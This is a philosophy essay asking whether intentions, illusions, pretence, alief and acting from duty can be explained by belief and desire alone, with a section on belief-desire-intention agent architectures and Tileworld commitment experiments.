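I think the third condition does not bring in intention under another name, or at least not obviously, although "without further practical reasoning" sounds a lot like "settled". The condition requires that a desire and a belief would cause something, and one can describe that without mentioning intentions.

King (2018) asks for more clarity here in *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, a commentary on Sinhababu's later book *Humean Nature*, and contrasts intention with practical reasoning to make the point.

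Sinhababu explains the features Bratman attributes to intentions mostly by how desires direct attention. A desire to go to Tanner makes a person think about what would get her there, so she notices the bus. He doesn't think people's tendency to leave their intentions alone needs much explanation, since they also leave most of their beliefs alone until something prompts them to reconsider.

He does think we need to explain why one intention excludes others that conflict with it, and he explains this by beliefs about the future. Suppose Mike has no wish to go to Tanner now, but believes at 8 a.m. that by noon he will have formed an intention to go. He won't make other plans for noon, because he doesn't expect to be free. This belief is enough to rule out the concert, even before he has the intention. People who already intend to do something usually believe they will do it, so the same explanation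 applies to them.

Sinhababu also describes a case similar to Nadia's. Tanya is on her way to the bar and wants vodka and tequila about equally. Her desires fluctuate slightly, perhaps because of something she sees, and her intention and her belief about what she will order change with them. Nadia could have picked her road in the same way. On Thursday night a memory of the sea briefly made the shore road a little more attractive. She noticed that she was leaning towards it and concluded that she would take it. By Friday the memory had faded and the roads were equally attractive again, but she still believed she would take the shore road, so she didn't plan for any other.

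This is a good explanation that uses only belief, desire and attention, but the belief is its weak point. If Nadia knows on Friday that she likes the roads equally, her desires give her no reason to expect to take one rather than the other. She could say that she usually does what she has decided to do, but in a tie Sinhababu explains this by her belief that she will. Her reason for believing she will take the shore road therefore depends on her already believing it. This circularity may be harmless, since the belief does turn out true. Still, it isn't much like her belief that the shore road has charging points, which would be just as true if she didn't hold it.

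Sinhababu's account does better when desires are strong and changeable. Susie intends to break up with Robert tonight, and she knows exactly how he will plead with her and how blue his eyes are. When he grins at her, she changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new. According to Sinhababu, this is because seeing something we want strengthens our desire for it much more than knowing about it does. Similarly, a hungry man who intends to eat three pies may reconsider after the first because he is less hungry. If intentions are desires, they should be as stable as desires are, and in these cases they seem to be. Bratman's theory doesn't by itself predict which intentions will last.

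But it does offer a reason to criticise Susie. She had settled the question knowing all the relevant facts, and then reopened it for no reason she would have accepted beforehand. On Sinhababu's account, one desire has become stronger than another, which is true but leaves out what she did wrong. He accepts this limit because he isn't trying to explain what makes actions rational.

### Is an intention a belief?

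Some philosophers, among them J. David Velleman, accept the odd kind of belief that Nadia's case seems to call for. They think that an intention *is* a belief about what one will do, held because holding it helps to make it true rather than because the evidence supports it. On this view, Nadia's picking the shore road consisted in coming to believe that she would take it. She didn't have to infer this from observing her own leanings on Thursday night.

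The view that intentions are beliefs explains much of what Bratman noticed. Sinhababu describes a man called Tim who intends to be at the cinema from six to eight and also at a restaurant at seven. If intentions are beliefs, Tim believes he will be in two places at once, and the fault in his plans is a contradiction in his beliefs. The view also partly explains why Nadia looks for a charging point on the shore road. She believes she will drive that way and that she can't do so without charging the car, so she ought to believe she will charge it there.

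However, she can believe that she will take the shore road without having decided to. Suppose that on Thursday evening, before she has made up her mind, a friend shows her that she has taken the shore road on each of her last thirty visits. This persuades her that she will take it again, but she may still wonder whether to. A defender of the view will say that this belief isn't an intention because it rests on evidence. That seems right, but then two beliefs with the same content can differ in whether they settle what to do, and that difference is what we wanted to understand.

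People can also intend to do something without believing that they will, or even that they are doing it. A patient recovering from paralysis may try to clench his fist without knowing whether his hand is moving. Kieran Setiya thinks that belief and intentional action are closely tied, but his principle allows for this. It requires only that someone who does something intentionally believes that she is doing it, or is more confident that she is than she would otherwise be. If she does it by doing something else, it is enough that she meets this condition for that other action.

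Sinhababu replies with a strange case. Bridget often bounces in her chair without meaning to. A wizard tells her, falsely, that he has put a spell on her: if she ever intends to bounce, she will freeze and only seem to herself to be bouncing. She is 99 per cent sure that he is telling the truth. Then a demon appears who eats everyone who isn't bouncing. Bridget, who has been bouncing unintentionally, can't help starting to bounce on purpose, and so concludes that there is only a 1 per cent chance that she is still bouncing. Her intention has therefore made her *less* confident that she is doing what she intends.

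By Lewis's standard, one bizarre case does little damage to a theory, but neither the patient's case nor the basketball player's is bizarre. Defenders of the belief view can say that the player believes only that he will try. His intention then still comes with a belief, but the belief doesn't match what he intends, which is for the ball to go in.

Nadia's case therefore complicates the reduction but doesn't refute it. A stronger desire for the shore road doesn't explain how she thinks on Friday. A belief explains it better, provided she keeps the belief without the usual support and it guides her planning in a way that the belief based on her last thirty visits didn't. Bratman would say that such a belief is an intention with a different label. A reductionist can answer that it is still a belief, and that people have several kinds of belief.

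### Intention in the design of artificial agents

Sinhababu claims only that human intentions consist of desires and beliefs. Following Bratman, he grants that people could build artificial intelligences whose intentions consist of something else. Computer scientists took up Bratman's ideas in the 1980s, and they too disagreed about whether to define intention or treat it as basic.

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), define it. Their basic attitudes are belief and goal, and from these they construct a *persistent goal*. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* when three things are true:

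$$\text{GOAL}(p \text{ later})\ \wedge\ \text{BEL}(\neg p)\ \wedge\ \big[\text{GOAL}(p \text{ later}) \text{ lasts until } \text{BEL}(p) \vee \text{BEL}(\text{never } p)\big]$$

"Intention Is Choice with Commitment" defines intention in terms of persistent goals. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if it has the goal that *p* will be true later, believes that *p* isn't true now, and won't give up the goal until it believes either that *p* has come true or that *p* never will. The last condition is the commitment in the title. To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of having done it after believing that one was about to do it. The belief condition rules out accidents. If Nadia intends to take the shore road but ends up on it only because she missed a turning, she hasn't carried out her intention.

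The commitment clause is very strict. Suppose that on Friday afternoon Nadia changes her mind on a whim. She gave up the goal without believing that she had achieved it or that she couldn't, so by this definition she never had a persistent goal and never intended to take the shore road. But she did intend to on Thursday night. Cohen and Levesque also define a looser commitment, which an agent may drop when some specified condition changes, for example if her sister cancels the visit. But this definition still implies that Nadia never had the intention if she gives up the goal on a whim.

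In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) treat intention as a third basic attitude, alongside belief and goal. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) They represent the future as a tree that branches wherever the agent has a choice. For Nadia's Saturday, the tree branches where the two roads part. Her belief tree includes both roads, because she believes she can take either. Her goal tree can also include both, since she would be content with either. When she picks the shore road, her intention tree loses the inland branch and the other two trees stay the same. Bratman would describe her choice the same way.

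Rao and Georgeff then treat commitment as a policy for revising intentions, and not as part of what an intention is. They describe three such policies:

| Policy | The agent keeps an intention until | A landslide closes the shore road | Her sister cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | She believes she has carried it out | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Single-minded | She believes that, or stops believing it is possible | Drops it | Keeps it |
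| Open-minded | She believes she has carried it out, or it is no longer one of her goals | Drops it | Drops it |

An agent that changes its mind on a whim follows none of these policies, but it can still have had an intention.

The two systems also differ over side effects. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt, but she doesn't intend the pain. In Cohen and Levesque's system, whatever an agent believes is inevitable becomes one of its goals. Rao and Georgeff point out that the patient in this system avoids intending the pain only if she will at some point stop believing that the filling will hurt. Their own system avoids this problem by letting an agent aim at futures that it doesn't believe possible, including one with a painless filling. Sinhababu's account reaches the same result more simply, because the patient doesn't want the pain and so can't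 intend it.

Cohen and Levesque's system and Rao and Georgeff's both include something besides belief and desire that changes when an agent chooses, although it would be natural to count Cohen and Levesque as supporters of the belief-desire reduction and Rao and Georgeff as opponents. Rao and Georgeff call it intention, and Cohen and Levesque include it in their notion of a goal. In both systems, a goal is more than a desire. Rao and Georgeff explain that an agent's desires may conflict, whereas its goals are desires it has *chosen*, which must be consistent and which it must believe it can achieve. Cohen and Levesque's goals also represent what the agent has chosen, so when Nadia picks the shore road, her goals in their sense change even though her desires don't.

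Rao and Georgeff claim that intention, as they treat it, can't be reduced to belief and desire. This is true in their logic, where an agent can have a goal without the corresponding intention, because they gave intention its own symbol and rules. They could have done the same for disappointment, but that wouldn't show that human disappointment is irreducible. They also note that Cohen and Levesque's committed agents correspond to agents in their own system, provided those agents' beliefs are true. So two designers could disagree about which attitudes are basic and still build agents that behave alike.

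### Agents that keep reconsidering

Another kind of argument came from experiments. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff simulated a robot collecting points on a grid, where the points appeared, disappeared and changed in value. They compared a "cautious" robot, which made a new plan after every change, with a "bold" one, which reconsidered its plan only at crucial moments, and varied how fast the grid changed.

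Georgeff and colleagues present the result as a case for intentions. In Georgeff's view, classical decision theory would have the robot replan every time, while conventional software would stick to its plan regardless. He reports that the conventional software did better than constant replanning when the grid changed slowly, but quickly became worse as the changes sped up. He concludes that a robot should commit to its plans and reconsider them only when it matters. He calls these committed plans intentions and describes them as the "third necessary component" of the system's state, after beliefs and goals.

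In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer version of the same kind of world, called Tileworld. Her agent carried tiles to holes and earned more if their shapes matched. It also had to build stockpiles of tiles and keep itself fuelled, and it burned fuel faster the more tiles it carried. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 speeds of change. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered its plan before finishing it, while the least committed one stopped to think about every change it noticed. Each combination had 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks, where one tick is the time the agent needs to move one unit of distance.

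More committed agents tended to do better. The table compares the most committed agent with the least committed one. The *t* value measures the difference between their average scores relative to how much scores varied from trial to trial, so a higher value is stronger evidence of a real difference.

| Speed of change | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
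| *t* | 1.12 | 3.13 | 3.15 | 4.13 | 5.73 | 6.69 | 7.00 | 4.91 | 3.16 | 2.26 | 0.71 |

The difference was statistically significant except at the slowest and fastest speeds. In the slowest world, scores varied widely because an agent sometimes had time to complete every task. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything. Between these extremes, commitment first became more valuable as the world sped up, since agents had more new options to consider and less time to consider them. Then it became less valuable, because an agent that could finish only a few tasks lost more by ignoring a good opportunity. Commitment also had diminishing returns, and beyond a certain point, making an agent more committed didn't improve its score.

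These results support Bratman's explanation of what plans are for, at least in a simple world where thinking takes time. They don't show that a plan is a third kind of state. Even the least committed agent had plans and merely interrupted them more often, so Pollack didn't compare agents with and without plans, only two ways of treating them. Decision theory can also justify commitment if it takes into account the time lost to thinking. If replanning loses the robot 3 points on average and gains it 2, carrying on maximises expected utility.

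A reductionist could even describe the committed robot in Sinhababu's terms. It has the goal of filling a certain hole and a stored prediction that it will be busy doing so, and this prediction keeps it from considering other holes. Georgeff allows for different ways of storing these states in a machine. He writes that a belief may be the value of a variable, and an intention may be a running process that the system can interrupt. Rao and Georgeff (1995) distinguish beliefs, desires and intentions by what they do. Beliefs represent the system's information, desires its motivation and intentions its deliberation. Pollack points out that someone could reject Bratman's claim that intentions focus reasoning and still find it useful to describe machines by their beliefs, desires and intentions.

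## Illusions and pretence

Another difficulty for Lewis's hope is that people can represent something as true without believing it. Two lines can look unequal to a woman who knows they are equal, and a child can pretend to pour tea from a pot she knows is empty. Neither state seems much like a desire. If they aren't beliefs either, then beliefs and desires don't account for every mental state.

### Lines that still look unequal

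Ruth measures two lines in a psychology textbook and finds that both are 6 centimetres long, but the one with arrow tails at its ends still looks longer than the one with arrowheads. This is the Müller-Lyer illusion. *The Müller-Lyer illusion explained by the statistics of image–source relationships* (Howe and Purves, 2005) reports that the effect can be predicted from a database of natural scenes. If vision relies on regularities in scenes generally, it's not very surprising that knowing the lengths of these two lines doesn't change how they look.

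Like a belief, Ruth's experience can be accurate or inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* describes an influential view on which the content of an experience consists of the conditions under which it is accurate. Ruth's experience would be accurate if one line were longer than the other, so it has the same direction of fit as a belief.

David Armstrong and George Pitcher thought that perceiving is just acquiring beliefs. Sanhueza Rodríguez (2020), in *The Ontological Importance of Being a Perceptual Attitude*, quotes Armstrong's 1968 definition, on which perception is nothing but acquiring true or false beliefs about the current state of one's body and surroundings. To have an illusion is then to acquire a false belief. Pitcher's 1971 definition is similar but covers only true beliefs that people acquire by using their sense organs.

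Part of this view's appeal was that it did not need sense-data. Many earlier philosophers had argued that if a line looks longer to Ruth when no line on the page is longer, she must be aware of a longer item that is private to her mind. A false belief requires no such item, since a man can wrongly believe that there is a burglar downstairs without there being a burglar in his mind.

Gareth Evans objected that this account explains perception by something more sophisticated, namely belief. He connected belief with judging and having reasons, whereas newborn babies and bats can perceive. Armstrong had anticipated this objection and called the word "belief" a "stumbling-block". He kept the word, but required very little for someone to count as having beliefs. A baby who responds systematically to blocks of different colours has colour concepts in his sense, even if she can't speak. Sanhueza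 Rodríguez concludes that Evans's objection doesn't apply to Armstrong and Pitcher. That seems right, but it is because their notion of belief is so undemanding.

### A belief held in check

Ruth is a harder case than the baby, because she doesn't seem to acquire the false belief at all. If offered a bet on the lines, she would bet that they were equal. Armstrong replied that she is inclined to believe that the lines differ, and would believe it if her other beliefs didn't prevent it. Desires work similarly, since a dieter who has firmly decided against the cake may still want it. Lewis's phrase about patterns of belief and desire, "actual or potential", also seems to allow for a belief that Ruth would have in other circumstances.

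It is hard to say which circumstances, though. If Ruth forgot her measurement, she might still distrust the lines because she knows that psychology textbooks often contain illusions. We would have to take away that knowledge too, and anything else that made her suspicious, which leaves only the claim that she would believe the lines were unequal if nothing stopped her.

Armstrong's reply also describes Ruth's experience by what it might have led to, even though she is having the experience now. An inclination to believe something isn't enough to make things look that way. A gambler with a strong hunch that the next card is an ace is inclined to believe it is, but the back of the card looks the same to him as any other.

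### Believing both

Quilty-Dunn, in *Believing in Perceiving*, defends a bolder answer, based on the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid's view. On this view, Ruth really believes that the lines are unequal for as long as she looks at them, even though she also believes that they are equal. Her eyes produce the first belief automatically, and she can't cancel it. She *endorses* only the second, meaning that she attributes it to herself and is willing to assert and defend it.

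Quilty-Dunn argues for the automatic step partly on the grounds that it is good design. An animal that sees a tiger is better off believing at once that there is a tiger than first checking whether that is plausible. A full check would also be unmanageable, because the animal would have to compare everything it saw with everything it believed. He also cites 1993 experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, in which people whose attention was overloaded drew inferences from statements they had been told were false. The experiments used verbal statements, and Quilty-Dunn notes that apparently nobody has tested whether the same happens with illusions.

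An obvious objection is that Ruth's supposed belief does almost none of the things that beliefs do, since she doesn't assert it, reason from it or act on it. Quilty-Dunn replies that a state is a belief because of what it is disposed to do, even if other states stop it from doing those things. If Mr Xi would rather stay on the couch, his thirst and his belief about the fridge don't move him, but they are still a desire and a belief. In ordinary cases, where nobody knows of any illusion, perceptual beliefs do everything that other beliefs do.

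This makes Quilty-Dunn's view different from that of philosophers who posit *seemings*, a separate attitude that presents something as so without being a belief. If a hungry man's experience includes the belief that there is an apple in front of him, that belief can combine directly with his desire for an apple and make him reach for it. A seeming would presumably have to produce a further state first. Quilty-Dunn also suggests a test with the Kanizsa triangle, a figure in which people see a triangle that isn't there. If they believe the triangle is there despite knowing better, they should take longer than people who aren't under the illusion to judge that there is no triangle.

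The result would be useful, but a delay could have causes other than belief. People are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green, even though they don't believe the ink is red. A delay would show that the false content interferes with the judgement, but not that anyone believes it.

The view also raises a problem about rationality. Ruth would have contradictory beliefs and would keep them however carefully she measured, yet she doesn't seem to be making any mistake. Quilty-Dunn can reply that a state may fall short of the standards for beliefs and still be a belief. He also mentions the idea that beliefs are stored in separate compartments, so a person may never compare two that contradict each other. But Ruth can attend to how the lines look and to the reading on her ruler at the same time, and she knows that they conflict.

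Anyone who takes this route must also say which beliefs are perceptual. In *Against the Very Idea of a Perceptual Belief*, Helton and Nanay (2023) consider distinguishing perceptual beliefs from others by what they are about, what justifies them and how they arise, and conclude that there is no unproblematic way to do so. Quilty-Dunn relies mostly on how they arise.

### Beliefs about how things look

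Kathrin Glüer removes the contradiction by treating a visual experience as a belief about how things *look*. On her view, Ruth believes that the lines look unequal and that they are equal, and both beliefs are true.

This also explains how knowledge of an illusion can weaken the evidence of the eyes, a problem Glüer takes up in *Intentionalism, defeasibility, and justification*. Her example is a book that looks red under red lighting, but lines will do as well. Suppose that Ruth, before looking, has a credence of 0.5 that two plain lines are unequal. Suppose also that unequal lines look unequal 90 per cent of the time, and equal ones do so 10 per cent of the time. When the lines look unequal to her, her credence should rise to 0.9:

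$$P(\text{unequal}\mid\text{look unequal})=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.5}=0.9$$

If adding the arrowheads and tails makes equal lines look unequal 90 per cent of the time too, the 0.1 becomes 0.9, and her credence should stay at 0.5. The lines look the same to her as before, but how they look is no longer evidence that they differ. We couldn't give this explanation if the content of her experience were simply that the lines are unequal, because the probability that they are unequal, given that they are unequal, is 1, and no fact about arrowheads can lower it.

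On Glüer's solution, Ruth's experience is misleading but not false, because beliefs about looks are very rarely false. Any error lies in going on to conclude that the lines differ. Glüer accepts this in *Illusory looks*. It is a respectable view of illusions, but it means rejecting the ordinary thought that Ruth's eyes are getting the lines wrong.

Another problem arises when Ruth shuts her eyes. She still believes that the lines look unequal, and could say so in an exam next week, but she no longer has the experience. Glüer thinks experiences are a special kind of belief, so she can say that Ruth has lost the special kind and kept an ordinary one. But the content of the belief doesn't supply the sensory part of seeing, so that part has to come from something else.

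### The child and the empty cup

The psychologist Alan Leslie held a tea party with two-year-olds, who pretended to fill two cups from an empty bottle. He then turned one cup upside down, shook it and put it back. When he asked which cup was empty, the children pointed to the one he had turned over, although both had been empty all along.

A child who does this isn't under an illusion. Nothing looks wet to her, and she can stop whenever she likes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats imagining as a problem for classifying attitudes by direction of fit. We typically imagine things we believe are false, so imagining, unlike belief, doesn't aim to get the world right. It isn't like desire either, because someone who imagines that a banana is a telephone doesn't aim to turn it into one.

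In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* (2000), Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose that the mind has a store for imagined contents that is separate from its store of beliefs. (A "store" is a role that contents play, not necessarily a place in the brain.) Maya's game begins when the thought that both cups contain tea enters her store of imagined contents. Much of what she believes about cups and liquids is available there too, except where it clashes with the game. She reasons from imagined contents with the same mechanisms she uses to reason from beliefs, so when Leslie turns the cup over, Maya works out that its tea has gone. Her belief that there was never any tea doesn't change.

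Maya also acts out the pretence, and Nichols and Stich explain this by an ordinary desire. She wants to behave roughly as people would if the cups had tea in them, and she has beliefs about how they would behave. So their theory adds one attitude to belief and desire without changing the account of desire.

David Velleman thought that this made pretence sound too much like acting in a play. A boy absorbed in being an elephant doesn't seem to be studying how to resemble one. Tyler Doggett and Andy Egan proposed in 2007 that such a child has desire-like imaginings as well as belief-like ones. On their view, he imagines that he is an elephant and has an imaginative counterpart of a desire to spray water, which together move him much as a belief and a desire would. This fits the child's absorption well, but it fits less well with how reliably children keep a game within bounds. A hungry boy who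 pretends that mud is chocolate cake seldom swallows it, and the natural explanation is that his real beliefs and desires still control what he does.

### Wanting Cordelia to live

Theatre provides another argument for desire-like imaginings. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft also defended such imaginings in *Recreative Minds* (2002). Suppose Yusuf is watching *King Lear*, and towards the end he seems to want Cordelia to live. But he doesn't believe she exists, and he doesn't want the play to end differently. He would feel cheated if she survived. If he has no real desire that Cordelia live, then perhaps he has something that is to desire as imagining is to belief.

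A reductionist can reply that Yusuf has two conflicting desires about the play. He wants the story to end with Cordelia alive, but he wants more strongly to see the tragedy Shakespeare wrote. People do have desires about how stories end. In 1681 Nahum Tate rewrote *King Lear* so that Cordelia survived, and English audiences watched his version for about a century and a half.

That doesn't settle what Yusuf wants. The dieter is at least a little pleased when someone hands him cake. If Yusuf were like him, a happy ending would give him some pleasure along with the annoyance. Perhaps it would, but he may sincerely say that it wouldn't. The reductionist then has to say that Yusuf wanted the happy ending only while he was caught up in the story, but being caught up in a story is one of the things that imagining was supposed to explain.

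### Pretending with beliefs, desires and intentions

Peter Langland-Hassan argues in *Explaining Imagination* (2020) that we need neither the separate store nor the desire-like imaginings. To pretend, on his view, is roughly to act with the intention of making something resemble what it is not, while believing that it isn't that thing and won't become it. Applied to Maya, the explanation goes like this:

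1. She believes that both cups are empty.
2. She wants to play at tea parties, and so intends to make what she is doing resemble one.
3. When Leslie tips the cup, she draws on what she already believes about cups, for instance that tea runs out of a full cup if someone turns it over.
4. She concludes that, to keep up the resemblance, she should treat this cup as the empty one and the other as full.
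5. She points to the cup that he tipped.

At each step, the thought that the cup is full occurs only inside a larger belief, about what happens to full cups or what would resemble one. These larger beliefs are true, and Maya can hold them in the ordinary way, without having a special attitude to the thought that the cup is full.

The natural objection to the third step is that, to work out what would happen if the cup were full, we must first *suppose* that it is full and see what follows. Supposing would then be a further attitude, and the account would need something equivalent to Nichols and Stich's store. Langland-Hassan answers that people can often reach such conclusions from general beliefs. Maya has seen many cups tip over, and she can apply what she learned from them without supposing anything about this one.

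This is convincing for spilt tea, but games don't always follow from what a child knows about the world. Suppose Maya announces that the teapot is a dragon and that it's sulking because nobody has sung to it. Her beliefs about teapots and dragons didn't lead her to this idea. Langland-Hassan can say that she chose to continue the game this way, and that a choice is a kind of intention. But the idea of a sulking dragon had to occur to her before she could choose it, and merely entertaining an idea is neither believing it nor wanting it to be true.

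Langland-Hassan also uses intentions to explain imagining. He wants to explain it by attitudes that we need anyway, and intention may well be one of them. But Lewis hoped to need only beliefs and desires, so even if Langland-Hassan's explanation succeeds completely, Lewis's view still depends on whether intentions are a separate kind of state, the question raised by Nadia and her two roads.

### The glass walkway

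*Alief and Belief* (Gendler 2008) begins with a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. A visitor may know that the glass will hold her and still tremble when she steps onto it. Her trembling is like Ana's fear of the spider. To explain such reactions, Gendler introduces a new kind of state, which she calls *alief*.

An alief combines a way of representing the situation, a feeling and a readiness to act. On the walkway these might be a long drop, terror and an urge to get back to the rim. The surroundings trigger all three, whatever the visitor believes about the glass. Gendler also draws on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, whose participants watched him fill two bottles with sugar. They labelled one bottle "sodium cyanide" themselves, and were then reluctant to eat from it. In a later experiment, people were also reluctant when the label read "*not* sodium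 cyanide". A belief that the bottle doesn't contain poison ought to reassure them, so the reluctance seems more likely to come from an association with the word "cyanide".

Critics accept that the trembling and the reluctance occur, but doubt that explaining them requires a new kind of mental state. Eric Mandelbaum argues that if an alief represents the walkway *as* dangerous, it is hard to tell from an irrational belief, and if it only links the idea of a drop with a feeling, it is an association of a kind that psychologists already recognised. Quilty-Dunn argues along similar lines, and adds that aliefs, as Gendler describes them, can't be accurate or inaccurate, so they can't play the role of a perceptual experience like Ruth's.

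The simplest version of the reply combines belief with habit. The visitor correctly believes that she is high up, she can see the drop, and she has spent her life drawing back from edges. The habit operates whatever she believes about the glass. A driver in a hired automatic may reach for a gear lever that isn't there, and nobody would say he believed it was there. Some parts of an alief can also occur without the others. A window cleaner sees the drop and keeps his weight back, but he stopped being frightened years ago. If seeing, feeling and acting separate this easily, there is less reason to think they make up a single state.

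Whether the visitor believes the walkway is dangerous may depend on whether speech or behaviour should decide when the two conflict, and philosophers disagree about that. Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* opposes the view that people in such cases believe what they say. But most of the visitor's behaviour agrees with what she says, as Ana's did when she queued to walk on the glass.

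A habit is not a belief or a desire, so the reply does add an ingredient. But the habit doesn't represent anything, so Lewis could treat it as he might treat a pang of fear.

### How broad can belief be?

Maya's tea party needs no unusual notion of belief. Anything that ordinary beliefs and desires don't explain, such as her entertaining the thought of a sulking dragon, may be a further attitude. It would be perverse to call it a belief, since Maya isn't even tempted to think it true. Ruth's case is harder to fit to the ordinary notion of belief. Quilty-Dunn extends that notion to include a state that Ruth rejects, and Armstrong to include one that she would have if nothing stopped her.

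We could easily stretch the word "belief" further, to cover every state that can be accurate or inaccurate. Ruth's experience would then qualify. So would the state of her visual system that registers the tiny difference between the images in her two eyes, although she is unaware of this state and can't use it to think about anything else. Stich (1978) calls such states *subdoxastic*, meaning below the level of belief. He points out that people readily and consistently tell them apart from beliefs, which is evidence that the distinction has some basis. If we ignore the distinction, every state with belief's direction of fit counts as a belief, but only because that is all the word now means. Lewis's broad sense of "desire" had the same defect.

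A broad notion of belief isn't trivial if it still rules something out. *Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum 2017) ties belief to generalisations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs. On that view, Ruth might turn out not to believe that the lines are unequal. If the supposed belief never led to an inference, even when she was distracted, and never combined with a desire, that would be good evidence that she doesn't have it. The broad notion becomes trivial only if its defenders answer every such finding by saying that something must have blocked the belief this time.

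Another approach is to understand belief through knowledge. Byrne takes up Timothy Williamson's suggestion that mere believing is "a kind of botched knowing". This distinguishes Ruth's case from Maya's rather well. The look of the lines might count as a failed attempt to know their lengths, whereas pretending that a cup is full isn't an attempt to know anything. But Byrne notes that credences don't fit this account, because a credence of ½ that a coin will land heads is neither knowledge nor botched knowledge. A reductionist who adopted it could treat the illusion as a belief, but would have to give up decision theory, which relies on credences.

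There may also be no sharp boundary. Moore (2021), in *Belief and Cognitive Science*, considers a proposal to split belief into states that interact freely with the rest of a person's reasoning and states that are insulated from it, and argues that the evidence supports a spectrum instead. Ruth's experience would then be towards the insulated end. Suppose she has to cut two ribbons to the lengths of the lines, with a prize for accuracy. She cuts both to 6 centimetres because that is what she measured. We can explain what she does without adding that she also believes the lines to be unequal.

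## Acting from duty

Clara promised to help a former neighbour move house. On the day, she has slept badly, it is raining, and he now lives an hour away. She would be delighted if he rang to cancel. He doesn't ring, and she drives over because she thinks she ought to. If a friend asked whether she wanted to go, she would say no.

Mr Xi walked to the fridge because he wanted a drink and believed there was one inside. Clara has relevant beliefs but seems to lack a corresponding desire. If her belief that she ought to go was enough to get her out of bed, many ordinary actions can be explained without a desire. That would weaken the best reason for accounting for the rest of the mind in terms of belief and desire, which is that they explain people's actions so well.

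### The Humean theory of motivation

David Hume wrote that reason is, and ought only to be, "the slave of the passions". On the theory named after him, all motivation comes from desire, and reasoning only shows people how to get what they already want. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, divides the theory into two claims. One is that action requires a desire, and no other mental state except a belief about how to satisfy it. The other is that reasoning can change what someone desires only if it starts from a desire. (He leaves open whether every action needs even the belief. A man who wants to move his hand, and moves it, hardly has to believe that by moving his hand he will move his hand.)

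A Humean therefore has to identify a desire that moves Clara. Lewis (1988) discusses a similar case, a vote on a job. You would like to have Neiss as a colleague and want nothing to do with Meane, but you vote for Meane because you believe that appointing Meane would be better, all things considered. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold. You look forward to working with Neiss, but you desire to hire the best candidate without any such enthusiasm. Nobody has said that only warm desires can move people, so Clara may have a cold desire to keep her word.

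But why think that she *must* have one? Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, argues for this from direction of fit:

1. Someone who acts for a reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that calls for the world to match it.
3. A state that calls for the world to match it is a desire.

Smith explains direction of fit by what a state disposes a person to do. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it isn't, whereas a desire that it be so tends to persist and to make her change things. At eight o'clock Clara can see that she is still at home, which would have ended any belief that she was at her neighbour's house. The state that gets her into the car persists although she sees she isn't there, and it keeps her driving until she arrives. By Smith's test that state is a desire, even though she feels no enthusiasm.

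The weak point is that one state might pass both tests. Clara's belief that she ought to help responds to evidence, since she would drop it if she learned that her neighbour had hired a removal firm. It also seems to get her into the car. These two facts are consistent, because seeing that she is still at home isn't evidence against the belief that she ought to help. A Humean can answer that someone can have the belief without being moved by it. In a deep depression, Clara might be just as sure that she ought to go and still not get up. But this shows only that the belief doesn't always move her. It doesn't show that she needs something besides the belief when she isn't depressed, just as a damp match's failure to light doesn't show that dry matches need something besides striking and air.

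In his reply to Smith, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit praises Smith for clarifying the debate but denies that his arguments settle it in the Humeans' favor. Philosophers still dispute whether only beliefs can be accurate or inaccurate. In his book *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism* (2024), reviewed by Gregory (2026), Allan Hazlett argues that desires can be too.

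### Desires that come from reasoning

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), grants that anyone who pursues a goal intentionally has a desire for it in some sense, but denies that the desire must come first. Hunger comes over people, but they arrive at other desires by thinking. Clara reflects that she promised and that her neighbour is relying on her, concludes that she should go, and so comes to want to go. Her desire is then a consequence of what moved her. Smith's argument doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that she has a desire when she acts, not how she came to have it.

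Smith himself came to hold something close to this. In *The Moral Problem* he sets out three claims that are each plausible and seem to conflict:

- Moral judgements express beliefs about matters of fact.
- Someone who judges that it is right to do something is, other things being equal, motivated to do it.
- Motivation requires a desire as well as a belief, and neither implies the other.

His solution is that a moral belief can produce the desire. If Clara believes that she would want to keep her promise if she were fully rational, then, so far as she is rational, she will come to want to keep it. A desire still motivates every action. Sinhababu objects that this gives up Hume's main idea, since reason would no longer be a slave if it could "raise an army of new desires" against the ones a person already had.

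He would say that Clara's reasoning worked on her because she already wanted to keep her promises. Suppose her sister Dora made the same promise and has the same beliefs, including the belief that she ought to go, but stays in bed without a qualm. A Humean explains the difference by a desire that Clara had and Dora lacks. Nagel's followers would say that Dora isn't being fully rational. That may be a fair criticism of her, but it doesn't yet explain why Dora, unlike Clara, fails to reason her way to the desire.

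Nagel's challenge is also less damaging to Lewis's hope than it looks. Nagel changes the order in which beliefs and desires arise, but if reasoning creates the desire, Clara's mind still contains only those two kinds of attitude.

### Ordering a beer

Searle's *Rationality in Action* (2001) goes further, rejecting what he calls the classical model of rationality, on which all reasons for action depend on desires. In one of his examples, retold in the course notes *Searle, Chapter One, The Classical Model & Its Weaknesses*, a man orders a beer in a bar and drinks it. When the bill comes, he says that he has looked through his desires and can't find one to pay the bill. This is absurd because, on Searle's view, the man intentionally created a reason to pay when he ordered and drank the beer, and that reason holds whatever he now wants. Searle calls this a *desire-independent reason*, and Clara's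 promise created one too.

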